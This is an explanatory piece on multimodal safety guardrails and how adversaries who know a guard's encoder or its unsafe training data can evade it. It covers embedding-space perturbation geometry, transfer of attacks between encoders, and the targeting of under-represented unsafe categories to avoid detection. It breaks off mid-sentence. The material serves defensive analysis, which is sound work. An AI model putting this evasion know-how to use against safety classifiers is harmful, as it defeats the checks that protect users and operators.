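# Multimodal safety guardrails against adversaries who know the encoder or the unsafe training data

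## How a multimodal guardrail decides, and what an adversary may know about it

A multimodal guardrail is a component that checks whether content in two or more media, such as text, images, audio and video, breaks a safety policy. Companies that deploy AI models use guardrails to screen what users send, what the model returns, or both. Early guardrails were mostly lists of rules, while current ones are mostly neural networks. In these, an encoder turns an image, text or sound into a vector called an embedding. Later parts of the system, trained on labelled examples, use the embedding to classify the content as safe or unsafe.

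Developers commonly build guardrails on encoders that anyone can download and train them on published collections of unsafe content, so neither the encoder nor the training examples are much of a secret. An informed adversary is someone trying to get past a guardrail who knows its encoder, its unsafe training distribution (the kinds of unsafe content in its training data and how common each is), or both. How much this knowledge helps depends on where the encoder and training data enter the calculation of a verdict.

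### From request to verdict

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of several objects and types "how do I buy this". *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) gives this request as an example of a hard case. The paper describes a system of the same name, built at Meta. The system is a guard model, which is a guardrail trained as a separate model that returns a safe or unsafe verdict.

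The software first rescales the photograph into four chunks of 560 by 560 pixels, because the network accepts images only in a fixed format. With three colour values per pixel, that makes about 3.8 million numbers. The software also splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The encoder then maps the pixel values to vectors called embeddings, and a good encoder gives similar embeddings to pictures with similar content. The rest of the system has no access to the photograph itself, so two pictures with the same embedding will get the same verdict, even if a person would judge them differently.

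The embeddings go to a language model together with the text and fixed instructions. Chi and colleagues list four parts of the input: 13 numbered categories of unsafe content (from violent crimes to false information about elections), a statement of whether to judge the user's message or the model's reply, the conversation, and the required output format. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the violated categories on a second line.

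A single word looks like a yes-or-no matter, but there is a number behind it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability it puts on "unsafe" works as a score. Any guardrail of this general type computes

$$s(x) = g(\varphi(x)), \qquad \text{verdict} = \text{unsafe if } s(x) \ge \tau,$$

where $x$ is the preprocessed request, $\varphi$ the encoder, $g$ the classifier that works on the embedding, and $\tau$ the threshold. Taking whichever of the two words is likelier amounts to a threshold of about one half. An operator who wants a stricter guard can lower it. The set of inputs whose score is exactly $\tau$ forms the decision boundary, and evasion means getting unsafe content to the safe side of it.

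Whether the request is unsafe depends on which object in the photograph the user means, and sometimes that is impossible to tell. Chi and colleagues recommend judging the model's reply in such cases, since the reply usually makes clear which object is meant.

### Counting mistakes

A guardrail's miss rate is the share of unsafe content it passes as safe, and its false-alarm rate is the share of safe content it flags as unsafe. Papers tend to report recall, the share of unsafe content the guardrail catches, which equals one minus the miss rate.

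On Meta's internal test set, Llama Guard 3 Vision missed 37.7% of unsafe user prompts and flagged 5.2% of safe ones. For replies, those rates were 8.4% and 1.6%. Chi and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, with the same list of categories and no further training. It missed only 15.7% of unsafe prompts but flagged 48.5% of safe ones, partly because the testers counted its refusals to classify a request as "unsafe" verdicts. A guardrail can lower its miss rate by blocking more safe prompts, so the two rates need to be read together.

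The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common unsafe prompts are. If 1% of 10,000 prompts were unsafe, a guardrail with Llama Guard 3 Vision's error rates for prompts would miss 38 of the 100 unsafe prompts and flag about 515 of the 9,900 safe ones, so roughly nine in ten flags would be mistakes. On Meta's test set, where unsafe prompts were far more common, 89% of flags were correct.

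Many evaluations report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct). F1 is useful for ranking guards, but it hides variation between categories. Llama Guard 3 Vision scores 0.938 on replies overall, but its scores for single categories range from about 0.70 to above 0.99. An average false alarm rate can also hide variation. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA guard that wrongly flags 3.0% of harmless images on average across three test sets. Most of these false alarms come from scanned forms and other documents, which can resemble private records.

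### Three designs

Llama Guard 3 Vision is an example of the most common design, the fine-tuned guard model. Its developers fine-tuned a general vision-language model, the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, on 22,500 labelled prompts with images and 40,034 labelled conversations with replies. During training they randomly dropped categories that the example did not violate and shuffled the category numbers, so that the model would rely on the written policy rather than a memorised layout. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 is built the same way from a smaller model, Google's Gemma 3-4B, with training data in 12 languages. It also accepts a custom policy from the operator with each request.

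Running a second large model over every request costs time and money. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, avoid this by attaching a small classifier to the model that is already answering the user. As a large model processes a request, each of its layers produces vectors anyway. The question is which layer to tap. Verma and colleagues want one where a picture and its caption have similar vectors, so that what the classifier learns from one medium carries over to another, and they measure this with what they call the U-Score:

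$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos(a_i, b_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \ne j}\cos(a_i, b_j).$$

Here $a_i$ is the vector for picture $i$, $b_i$ is the vector for its caption, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The first term averages over matching pairs and the second over mismatched ones. In Molmo-7B, an open vision-language model, the score peaks at layer 22 of 28. OmniGuard averages that layer's vectors over all tokens to get one embedding, then feeds it to a network with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. Training updates only this network and leaves the large model unchanged. OmniGuard took 0.04 seconds to classify AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful text prompts, on average over five language versions, compared with 4.85 seconds for the fastest separate guard model.

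OmniGuard detected an average of 95.4% of harmful requests across six image-and-text benchmarks after training on about 3,500 image-query pairs. Those benchmarks contain only harmful requests, so the figure measures only the miss rate, and a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The lack of a false-alarm rate is more worrying because the training set had only 517 harmless pairs, all from one source. The method is also inherently limited because the large model's vectors will give the classifier little useful information about inputs the model can't interpret.

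Reasoning guards instead spend more computation on each verdict. Some content is harmful only when media are combined. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the sentence "I want to fly" next to a picture of a person standing on a rooftop. (This system appeared in December 2025 and is unrelated to the OmniGuard of May 2025. Below, OmniGuard always means the earlier system, the small classifier.) The paper treats a guardrail as a function that takes content and a policy and returns a safety label, the categories violated and a written explanation.

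*GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail that covers text, images, video and audio and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The team collected 181,000 samples from existing safety datasets and had larger models write step-by-step justifications for the known labels. They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that handles all four media, on these samples and justifications. They then ran the tuned model eight times on each training item and kept the items it judged correctly only some of the time, which lie near the decision boundary. They used these items for a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts and penalized length when the verdicts on both prompt and reply were correct. The larger model's average output shrank from 280 tokens to 177, and F1 on prompts rose from 85.4% to 86.4%.

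The headline image F1 of 92.4% needs some care because it weights each benchmark by size, and nearly half of the image samples come from SPA-VL, a dataset that also supplied training data. The guard scores 99.6% on SPA-VL and between 71% and 82% on three of the other four image sets. Nemotron 3.5 can run with or without reasoning, but Singh and colleagues found that turning reasoning on did not uniformly improve F1. They recommend the direct verdict, without reasoning, when speed matters.

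Preprocessing matters more for video. GuardReasoner-Omni was trained on one frame per second, up to 128 frames per video, with each frame reduced to about 50,000 pixels. It therefore classifies a reduced version of the video.

The three designs differ in where the encoder ends and the classifier begins, but all learn from labelled unsafe examples, unlike one-class detectors, which train only on ordinary inputs.

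### Perturbation budgets

To say how well a guardrail stands up to altered inputs, a tester has to say how much alteration is allowed. The perturbation budget is the largest change to an input that a test or guarantee allows. For images the usual figure is 8/255. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the budget lets each value move by at most 8 of those 255 steps, up or down. A value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. With values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the condition on an altered image $x'$ is

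$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \tfrac{8}{255}.$$

That is about 3% of the full range. The limit applies to each value separately, so all 3.8 million values in the Llama Guard example may change at once, and a person comparing the two pictures will usually notice little. The permitted images fill a box around the original. Some tests and proofs limit the Euclidean distance instead, so the permitted images fill a ball. A result for one shape does not necessarily hold for the other.

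Chi and colleagues use 8/255 as the small limit on changes to each pixel value in their robustness tests, to represent an adversary who needs the picture to keep its meaning. Their largest setting, 255/255, imposes no limit. The convention comes from research on image classifiers, and a result at 8/255 applies only to changes within that limit. A cropped or redrawn picture may look just as harmless to a person but far exceed it. Text has no equally natural scale, because even the smallest edit swaps one symbol for another.

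### What an adversary may know

A budget limits what an adversary can do to an input. What the adversary knows is a separate matter, and the standard way of describing it is older than multimodal guardrails. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of research on attacks against machine learning, write the adversary's knowledge as

$$\theta = (D, X, f, w).$$

$D$ is the training data, and $X$ is the feature representation, the form in which content reaches the learning system. $f$ is the learning algorithm, including the objective it minimises in training, and $w$ is the parameters that training produced, along with the settings used in training. A hat over a letter means that the adversary has only an approximation. For example, $\hat{D}$ is data that the adversary collected from a similar source. A model trained on $\hat{D}$ is called a surrogate because it stands in for the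 model whose details are unknown.

Knowledge of the encoder belongs under $X$, because the classifier receives content as embeddings. If the encoder's weights are public, the adversary also has that part of $w$ and can compute the embedding of any input. OmniGuard fits this scheme well. Its $X$ is the averaged output of layer 22 of Molmo-7B, its $f$ is a small network with two hidden layers, and only that network's parameters are specific to the guard. A fine-tuned guard fits less well, because its training may have changed the encoder, in which case someone who has only the public base model has $\hat{X}$ rather than $X$. Biggio and Roli treat the pixels as the features of an image network, which would put the encoder inside $f$ and $w$. For guardrails, it makes more sense to treat the encoder's output as the features, because the encoder is the part developers most often take ready-made.

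Knowledge of the unsafe training distribution belongs under $D$. An adversary may have the training examples, the names of the datasets they came from, or only the list of policy categories and a rough idea of how common each one is. Even the categories and their rough frequencies are enough to start assembling a $\hat{D}$.

A white-box adversary knows all of $\theta$. A grey-box adversary typically knows $X$ and $f$ and has to approximate the rest, which gives $(\hat{D}, X, f, \hat{w})$; if the algorithm is unknown too, $f$ becomes $\hat{f}$. A black-box adversary has to approximate all four components. Biggio and Roli object to the idea that black-box adversaries know nothing. Anyone who uses a classifier knows what task it performs, so they also know roughly what data its developers trained it on and what kind of features could matter. A published usage policy reveals a fair amount about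 a guardrail.

The current reference for these terms is *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in March 2025. It defines them in its chapter on predictive AI, which suits guardrails because even a guard built from a generative model is used to produce a label. In a white-box attack, the adversary has full knowledge of the system, "including the training data, model architecture, and model hyperparameters" (NIST, 2025), and of any defences, which have no separate letter in $\theta$. A black-box adversary has minimal or no knowledge of the system but may be able to submit queries and read the results. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. NIST's examples include an adversary who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data, and one who knows the feature representation and has data distributed like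 the training set.

By that wording, someone who downloads a guard's weights without its training data is a grey-box adversary. But Chi and colleagues describe their tester as having "full white-box access" because the architecture and parameters are public. Work on guardrails often uses "white-box" in this looser sense, to mean that $w$ is known, whether or not $D$ is. When a paper reports a white-box result, it is therefore worth checking which of the four components the tester knew.

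For open-weight guards, those whose parameters anyone can download, the answer is usually most of them:

| Guard | Encoder or base model ($X$) | Training data ($D$) | Algorithm ($f$) | Parameters ($w$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Llama 3.2 11B vision model | Sizes, origins and categories described | Main training settings published | Public |
| OmniGuard (May 2025) | Molmo-7B, layer 22 (for images) | Named public datasets; data released | Layer sizes published; code released | Base model public; classifier can be retrained from the release |
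| GuardReasoner-Omni | Qwen2.5-Omni, 3B and 7B | Source datasets named | Both training stages and their settings published | Public |
| Nemotron 3.5 | Gemma 3-4B | Released, except for some restricted items | Training settings published | Public |

Both $X$ and $f$ are public in every row, so the guards differ mainly in $D$. Nemotron 3.5 is the most open of the fine-tuned models. NVIDIA released its weights, its training data and the pipeline that generated the synthetic part of that data, and held back only what licences and privacy rules required. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the examples that help researchers train guards "may help adversaries infer category boundaries", and they ask users to handle the dataset as sensitive material.

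Even then, the release doesn't reveal the threshold, which is chosen by the operator who downloads the guard, or any custom policy the operator writes for Nemotron 3.5 to apply at inference time. An operator may also fine-tune the guard further on private examples, in which case outsiders can again only estimate $D$ and $w$.

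## Why knowing the encoder helps

A guardrail classifies embeddings, and an encoder can give very different embeddings to two images that look the same to a person. If a small change to an image moves its embedding across the decision boundary, the guardrail's classification changes. Few small changes do this, and an attacker without the encoder has to find them by trial and error, whereas an attacker with a copy can calculate how far and in which direction any small change moves an image's embedding.

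### A toy detector

Take a detector whose encoder produces embeddings $z$ of 1,024 numbers and whose classifier is linear:

$$s(z) = v \cdot z, \qquad \text{verdict} = \text{unsafe if } s(z) \ge \tau.$$

The vector $v$ holds the classifier's 1,024 weights. Suppose that $v$ has length 2 and that an unsafe image scores 0.6 above the threshold, so its margin $m$ is 0.6.

Shifting the embedding by $\Delta$ changes the score by $v \cdot \Delta$, which equals the length of $v$ times the length of $\Delta$ times the cosine of the angle between them. The score falls fastest when the shift points straight against $v$, and then each unit of distance lowers it by 2. The embedding therefore reaches the boundary after

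$$\frac{m}{\|v\|} = \frac{0.6}{2} = 0.3,$$

and no shorter shift in any direction gets there.

An adversary who doesn't know $v$ has to estimate the best direction. Let $c$ be the cosine between the estimate and the best direction. Only the part of the shift along the best direction lowers the score, so the adversary needs a shift of $0.3/c$. An estimate 60 degrees off ($c = 0.5$) only doubles the required shift, to 0.6, so even rough knowledge of the direction helps a lot.

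A blind guess does far worse, because in a space with many dimensions almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows that the squared cosine between a fixed direction and a random one averages $1/H$ in $H$ dimensions. With 1,024 dimensions, the typical (root-mean-square) cosine is therefore 1/32, and the shift needed is about 9.6. Using the mean absolute cosine instead, about 0.025, gives a shift of about 12. Half of all random directions also raise the score instead of lowering it. By a bound in the same paper, the chance that a random direction falls within 60 degrees of the right line is below one in $10^{55}$.

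Most adversaries are somewhere between exact knowledge and a blind guess. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, analysed a case that can serve as a rough model of partial knowledge. They supposed that changes can only use $k$ randomly chosen dimensions out of $d$, but that within those dimensions the change is the best one possible. For a linear classifier, the shift needed is then about $\sqrt{d/k}$ times the shortest one. In the toy detector this gives:

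| Dimensions the adversary can use well | Typical cosine | Shift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 (all) | 1 | 0.3 |
| 256 | 1/2 | 0.6 |
| 64 | 1/4 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 1/8 | 2.4 |
| 1 (a random direction) | 1/32 | 9.6 |

The figures are reliable for large $k$ but looser for small $k$, because single random directions vary a lot. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already proved the $\sqrt{d}$ gap in the last row for linear classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues extended the proof to decision boundaries with small curvature and found that their estimates matched the behaviour of several deep image networks.

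The toy detector uses unscaled embeddings. Many real systems first rescale every embedding to length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart and a shift of 9.6 is impossible. In those systems, the same reasoning applies to angles instead of distances.

### From embeddings to pixels

An adversary controls the image's pixels, so they can change its embedding only through the encoder. For a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$, the embedding moves by approximately $J(x)\,\delta$, where $J(x)$ is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives at that image. Multiplying by this matrix stretches some changes and shrinks others, so some move the embedding further than others of the same size. Anyone with the encoder's weights can compute the matrix, as Meta's testers could in their white-box test of Llama Guard 3 Vision. Without the weights, an adversary has to estimate it from a surrogate model or from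 the guard's outputs when queried.

The gap between a chosen change and a random one is even wider for pixels than for embeddings, because an image has more pixel values than an embedding has dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 values. Suppose the score rises or falls by 0.001 for each full unit of change in any one value. Moving one value by a step of 1/255 then changes the score by about 0.000004. If every value moves by one step, each in the direction that pushes the score the same way, the score changes by 0.59, almost the whole margin in the toy example. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the total is typically about 0.0015. The first total is about 388 times the second, which is the square root of the number of values.

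Measurements on real encoders show the same pattern. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a pair of encoders that gives similar embeddings to an image and a matching caption. It can classify a picture by finding the closest of several captions, such as "a photo of a beagle". In *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, Fu and Zhang (2026) report CLIP's undefended accuracy as a baseline for comparing defences. A white-box adversary with a budget of 1/255 cut that accuracy from 87.4% to 1.0% on a dataset of pet breeds, which is worse than guessing among the 37 breeds, and from 83.9% to 0.7% on photographs of food.

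In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared random noise with image changes chosen using full access to the encoder. They asked LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, to caption 100 images and counted a caption as correct if it was similar enough to the model's caption for the clean image. Accuracy was 92% on clean images, 69% with random noise, and between 1% and 3% with the chosen changes, which were kept within a budget of 16/255. The chosen changes reduced the cosine between the clean and altered embeddings to about 0.4 on average. For vectors of length 1, that is a shift of about 1.1 out of a possible 2.

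A large shift in an embedding doesn't always flip the verdict. Xia and colleagues also tested a protected version of EVA-CLIP, a relative of CLIP, against changes meant to move its embeddings as far as possible. At the largest budget, only 0.2% of images kept a cosine similarity above 0.5 to their original embedding. Yet in a separate test with the same type of change and budget, a classifier built on the protected encoder still labelled 82.4% of images correctly. In terms of the toy detector, most of the movement was perpendicular to $v$. An adversary who knows the encoder but not the classifier can move embeddings a long way, but still has to estimate which way to move them.

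### What the defender can guarantee

The same geometry gives the defender a guarantee. Suppose that an input change of size $\varepsilon$ never moves the embedding by more than $L\varepsilon$. The number $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant, and it limits how much the encoder can magnify any change. The toy detector's boundary is 0.3 away, so the verdict holds as long as

$$L\varepsilon < 0.3.$$

If $L$ is 3, no change smaller than 0.1 can flip the verdict. This holds even against an adversary who knows every parameter of the guard, because $L$ already accounts for the worst direction. Secrecy can only lower the adversary's $c$, by an amount the defender has to guess.

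Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, state the general rule that a whole network's guaranteed radius is the margin divided by the network's Lipschitz constant, $L$. When the network produces a separate score for each class and the budget limits Euclidean distance, the denominator is also multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$, because one change can lower the winning score and raise a rival score at the same time. If $L$ is known, applying the rule takes only one run of the network.

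On a 224 by 224 image, a change of 8/255 to every value has a Euclidean length of about 12.2. To guarantee the toy verdict against all such changes, a defender would need $L$ to be below 0.025, so the encoder would have to shrink every change at least 40-fold. Scaling down all the embeddings wouldn't help, because that would shrink the distance to the boundary too. The encoder has to shrink small changes while keeping safe and unsafe content well apart.

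Nobody usually knows a useful value of $L$ for an off-the-shelf encoder. An upper bound is easy to get by multiplying the layers' constants, but it tends to be far too large. For example, twenty layers that can each at most double a change give a bound of about a million, even if no actual change doubles at every layer. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) notes that theoretical bounds appear to be much larger than networks' true constants.

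Attention layers, which are central to most current encoders and guard models, make it harder to guarantee a small Lipschitz constant $L$. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Real inputs are bounded, so a finite constant does exist in practice (*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, 2025), but it can still be too large to give a useful guarantee. Researchers who want a small, known $L$ therefore tend to design networks specifically to have one. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes such a network with over a billion parameters, which mixes information across an image by shifting parts of it instead of using attention.

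Adversarial training can also make an encoder steadier, but it doesn't prove any bound on $L$.

### Shared encoders

Training a good encoder takes a lot of data and computing power, so developers reuse the few that are public. CLIP is popular because its image embeddings are already aligned with text embeddings. Some guards, such as OmniGuard, use a public model unchanged.

Gupta and colleagues analyse two guards with linear classifiers that have different encoders but return the same score for every image. The second guard's embeddings are a randomly rotated copy of the first's, and its classifier is rotated to match. When the embedding shift that most damages the first guard is applied directly to the second guard's embeddings, its effect is multiplied by the cosine between the two classifiers' weight vectors. With 1,024 dimensions, that is typically 1/32, the same as for a shift in a random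 direction. A change to the pixels, however, affects both guards equally, because they compute the same function of the pixels.

Real guards never match perfectly. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies how similarly the surrogate's and target's scores respond to small pixel changes as one of the main factors in whether an attack transfers. Guards that share an unmodified encoder are already partly aligned in this way, because the same pixel change moves the embedding identically in both and only their classifiers differ. If the cosine between the two classifiers' weight vectors is 0.5, an embedding shift aimed at one guard needs to be only twice as long to flip the other, assuming equal margins and weight lengths.

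One weak encoder can therefore affect every system built on it. The problem also extends beyond images. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (Liao, Ren et al., 2025) tested three public models that map several media into one shared embedding space. It kept the encoders fixed and classified each input by its closest category embedding, much as CLIP does with captions. For one of the models, UniBind, a white-box adversary with a budget of 2/255 cut accuracy by 95% on a standard image dataset, 89% on sounds and 51% on video. On three-dimensional point clouds, accuracy fell to zero. These tests did not measure safety classification, and a guard's classifier might be more or less robust, but a guard built on UniBind would rely on the same unstable embeddings.

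Fine-tuning the encoder weakens the link more the further it moves the encoder from the public version. Fine-tuning only the later layers leaves the encoder's weak directions unchanged.

Reuse also helps defenders, because they can replace a shared part everywhere at once. Xia and colleagues took versions of CLIP that other researchers had retrained for stability and put them, unaltered, into two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo. A guard built the same way could use a more stable encoder, although its developer would need to recheck the guard's verdicts.

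### Why images allow finer control than text

Nearly everything above assumes that an adversary can make very small changes and add them up, which images allow. If each of the 150,528 values in the earlier example can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, the number of slightly different versions of the image has more than 71,000 digits. With that many versions, an adversary can get close to almost any direction of change.

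Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. A message of 100 letters allows only 2,500 single-letter substitutions, and any of them may change how the software splits the text into tokens, which changes the embedding abruptly. An adversary who knows a text encoder can still calculate the best direction in which to move the embedding, but usually no text corresponds to the point it leads to. Changing many letters at once gives the adversary more options but soon makes the message unreadable.

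Researchers who try to make text encoders more robust run into the same limits. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes a way to do this for CLIP's text encoder by training it on sentences with whole-character edits. The method restricts the edits so that a sentence keeps its meaning. Without that restriction, text robustness improved but performance on images dropped significantly.

Text can only change in coarse steps, which makes its embeddings harder to steer but not stable. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reports an experiment with 190 search queries over more than a million video frames, in which small differences in wording changed which frames CLIP ranked highest. An adversary who doesn't know the encoder might still find a useful rewording by trying many. Knowing the encoder probably helps more with images, where there are too many dimensions for trial and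 error but calculation works well. Sound is closer to images than to text, since a recording is also a long list of numbers that can each change slightly.

### Transfer to other encoders

If an adversary's knowledge applies to only one encoder, a guard that uses a different encoder might be fairly safe. Two findings on this point seem to conflict.

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) induced false alarms in guard models. They report success rates of 75.6 to 85.9% on the guard they knew, but 0.7 to 3.7% on others. Reviewing earlier work, Xia and colleagues note that inputs built on several public encoders misled closed commercial models on captioning more than 90% of the time.

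The size of the changes probably doesn't explain the gap. Shi and colleagues used a budget of 16/255 by default, as did Xia and colleagues when they repeated the methods from the captioning work.

The number of encoders is a more likely explanation. A change fitted to one encoder can exploit quirks that no other encoder has. To work on several, it has to rely on something they share, which a new encoder may well share too. Xia and colleagues mention that earlier inputs based on CLIP and BLIP, another public image-text model, transferred well between open models but had limited effect on closed ones. Success rose when later researchers used more encoders, but they also changed how they matched the embeddings, so the number of encoders may not explain the whole increase.

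The researchers' aims also differed. Shi and colleagues considered an adversary who runs a competing service and wants to disrupt one guard without affecting their own. Low transfer suited that purpose, and the researchers did not try to increase it. Their 0.7 to 3.7% transfer was therefore incidental, and an adversary who tried to increase it might achieve much more.

Some of the difference between 90% and 4% may also come from how the two tasks are scored. A guard's verdict is either safe or unsafe, so a change that partly transfers may not alter it. Suppose an adversary shifts the toy detector's embedding by 0.6, twice the distance needed. On another guard with the same margin and weight length, the verdict flips only if the transferred shift has a cosine of at least 0.5 with that guard's best direction. At 0.4, the score still drops by 0.48, most of the way to the threshold, but the attack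 counts as a failure. Captioning gives more credit for partial success. In their own captioning experiments, Xia and colleagues counted a model as misled if its caption scored above 0.3 for similarity to the adversary's intended caption, while a correct caption had to score at least 0.5.

Shi and colleagues attribute the low transfer to the guards' different vision encoders. This fits the geometry, but the guards also differ in training data and policy categories, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. A cleaner test would compare transfer between guards that share an encoder but have different classifiers with transfer between guards that share training data but have different encoders.

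It is also unclear whether results for false alarms apply to misses. A false alarm requires moving safe content across the boundary to the unsafe side, while a miss requires the reverse, and safe and unsafe content can lie at quite different distances from the boundary. In Meta's ordinary tests, Llama Guard 3 Vision missed unsafe prompts at a much higher rate than it flagged safe ones. This suggests that many of the unsafe prompts it does catch are close to the boundary, where even a weakly transferred shift could cause a miss. If so, misses would transfer better than false alarms for that guard, but neither finding measures this.

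An operator who uses a different encoder will probably stop changes made for a single public one. The captioning results are a good reason not to rely on this defense against an adversary who has worked with several encoders.

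## Why knowing the unsafe training distribution helps

An adversary who knows which unsafe examples a guardrail was trained on may not need to alter anything, whereas one who exploits the encoder still has to alter an image. A guardrail is most reliable on the kinds of content that were common in its training data, but its policy usually forbids much more than that. Unsafe content can pass unaltered if it falls into a coverage gap, which is a kind of content that the policy forbids but the training data barely represents.

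### How coverage gaps arise

Training adjusts a classifier to make its average error on the training examples as small as possible. Suppose kind $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the unsafe examples, and $\ell_k$ is the classifier's average error on that kind. For the unsafe examples, training then minimises

$$\sum_k p_k\,\ell_k.$$

In a collection of 10,000 examples, a kind of unsafe content with a 0.1% share appears only ten times. Getting all ten wrong barely affects the training objective, so training does little to correct the errors. The classifier may still recognise this content if its embeddings resemble those of a more common kind. Otherwise, the result depends on which side of the decision boundary the embeddings happen to fall, and other content determined the position of that boundary.

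Training a classifier on one kind of harm may also help it detect other kinds less than one would expect. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculated a "harmfulness direction" in open language models as the difference between the average internal vectors of harmful and harmless instructions. This direction varied between categories of risk.

The toy detector from the previous section shows how this could let rare kinds of unsafe image pass. Suppose harmless images score 1.0 below the threshold on average and common kinds of unsafe image score 0.6 above it, a difference of 1.6. The classifier's weights point along the harmfulness direction of the common kinds. If a rare kind's direction is 60 degrees away, a shift of the same length raises the score by only 0.8. Those images score 0.2 below the threshold on average and pass. The link between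 harmfulness directions and real coverage gaps is an inference, and Zhao and colleagues measured the directions only for text.

A more robust encoder wouldn't help here. A guarantee that small input changes can't flip the guardrail's decision also applies to wrong decisions, so an unsafe image that already passes would continue to pass.

Training data can leave a guard weak on a medium, such as images, as well as on a subject. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProGuard* that the data behind existing multimodal guards is skewed towards text. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 Vision reached an average F1 of 85.7% on text prompts but 41.9% on prompts that combine text with an image. It scored zero on images alone because it flagged none of the unsafe ones, although Meta trained it on conversations and a bare image is an unusual input for it. ProGuard-7B, trained on roughly equal numbers of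 text, image and combined examples, scored 90.0% on text, 88.4% on combined prompts and 74.3% on images. ProGuard-7B also did worse on images despite its balanced data, so the image test is probably harder, and only part of Llama Guard's decline comes from its training data.

A good score for a broad risk category can also hide a poor score for one type of risk within it. Llama Guard 3 Vision has 13 categories, while the benchmark in *SingGuard* (2026) distinguishes more than 80 types of risk.

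Some risks fit no category on the list. To simulate this, Yu and colleagues removed half the categories from several lists and asked models whether a piece of unsafe content fitted any that remained. Two general commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, scored between 15% and 57% F1 across seven test sets, because they tended to force the content into a remaining category. ProGuard-7B, which was trained on this task, scored between 57% and 68%. A model that puts unsafe content in the wrong category has still flagged it, so these scores don't measure how often the models miss unsafe content.

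### The average and the worst kind

Take a guard that faces ten equally common kinds of unsafe content. It catches 97% of the content in nine of them and 40% in the tenth. Its average miss rate is

$$\frac{9 \times 3\% + 60\%}{10} = 8.7\%.$$

An adversary who picks a kind of unsafe input at random gets through 8.7% of the time, compared with 60% for one who knows which kind the guardrail is weak on. If attempts succeed or fail independently, the first adversary needs an average of 11 to 12 attempts and the second fewer than two. An operator who suspends accounts after several blocked requests would therefore probably stop the first adversary but never notice the second.

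Now suppose the developer adds training examples of the weak kind. The guard then catches 85% of that kind, but its catch rate on the other nine falls to 95%. The average miss rate falls modestly, from 8.7% to 6%, while the informed adversary's success rate falls from 60% to 15%. A developer who looked only at the nine familiar kinds would see the miss rate rise from 3% to 5% and might reject the change.

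The average miss rate also depends on how common each kind is in the test set. If the weak kind made up 1% of the unsafe test examples instead of 10%, the original guard's average miss rate would be 3.6%, but it would still miss 60% of the informed adversary's attempts. A kind that is rare in the training data is often rare in the test data as well, because developers tend to draw both from the same collections. *Omni-UBench* (2026), for example, describes a guardrail whose fine-tuning and evaluation data both draw on several of the same named datasets. The examples are separate, so memorised answers can't inflate the score, but a kind that is missing from those datasets is missing from that part of both the training and test data.

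The 60% figure applies to an adversary who doesn't care which kind of unsafe content gets through. An adversary who wants one particular kind succeeds as often as the guardrail misses that kind, regardless of what they know about the other kinds.

### Public prompts and new ones

Few studies relate a guard's miss rate to the actual make-up of its training data. A rougher approach is to compare its results on well-known public prompts, which resemble its training data or may even be part of it, with its results on unpublished prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) made this comparison for ten text guards, using 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Each guard judged each prompt once.

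Young reports accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, on both sets for nine of the guards, and all nine did worse on the new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B scored highest on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but fell to 33.8% on the new ones, a drop of 57.2 points. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

Young concludes that guards should be judged mainly on their ability to generalise. The drop in score from public to new prompts is a poor measure of this, because a guard that does badly on public prompts cannot drop much further. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, a newer IBM guard, had a larger drop than its older relative (37.9 points) because it scored far higher on public prompts, but the two scored about the same on new prompts (46.9% for the newer guard).

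The two sets also contain very different shares of harmless prompts. Young's totals imply about 500 among the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 among the 145 new ones. A guard that passed everything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one without treating any prompt differently. Combining Young's accuracy figures with these counts gives approximate miss rates for the harmful prompts alone:

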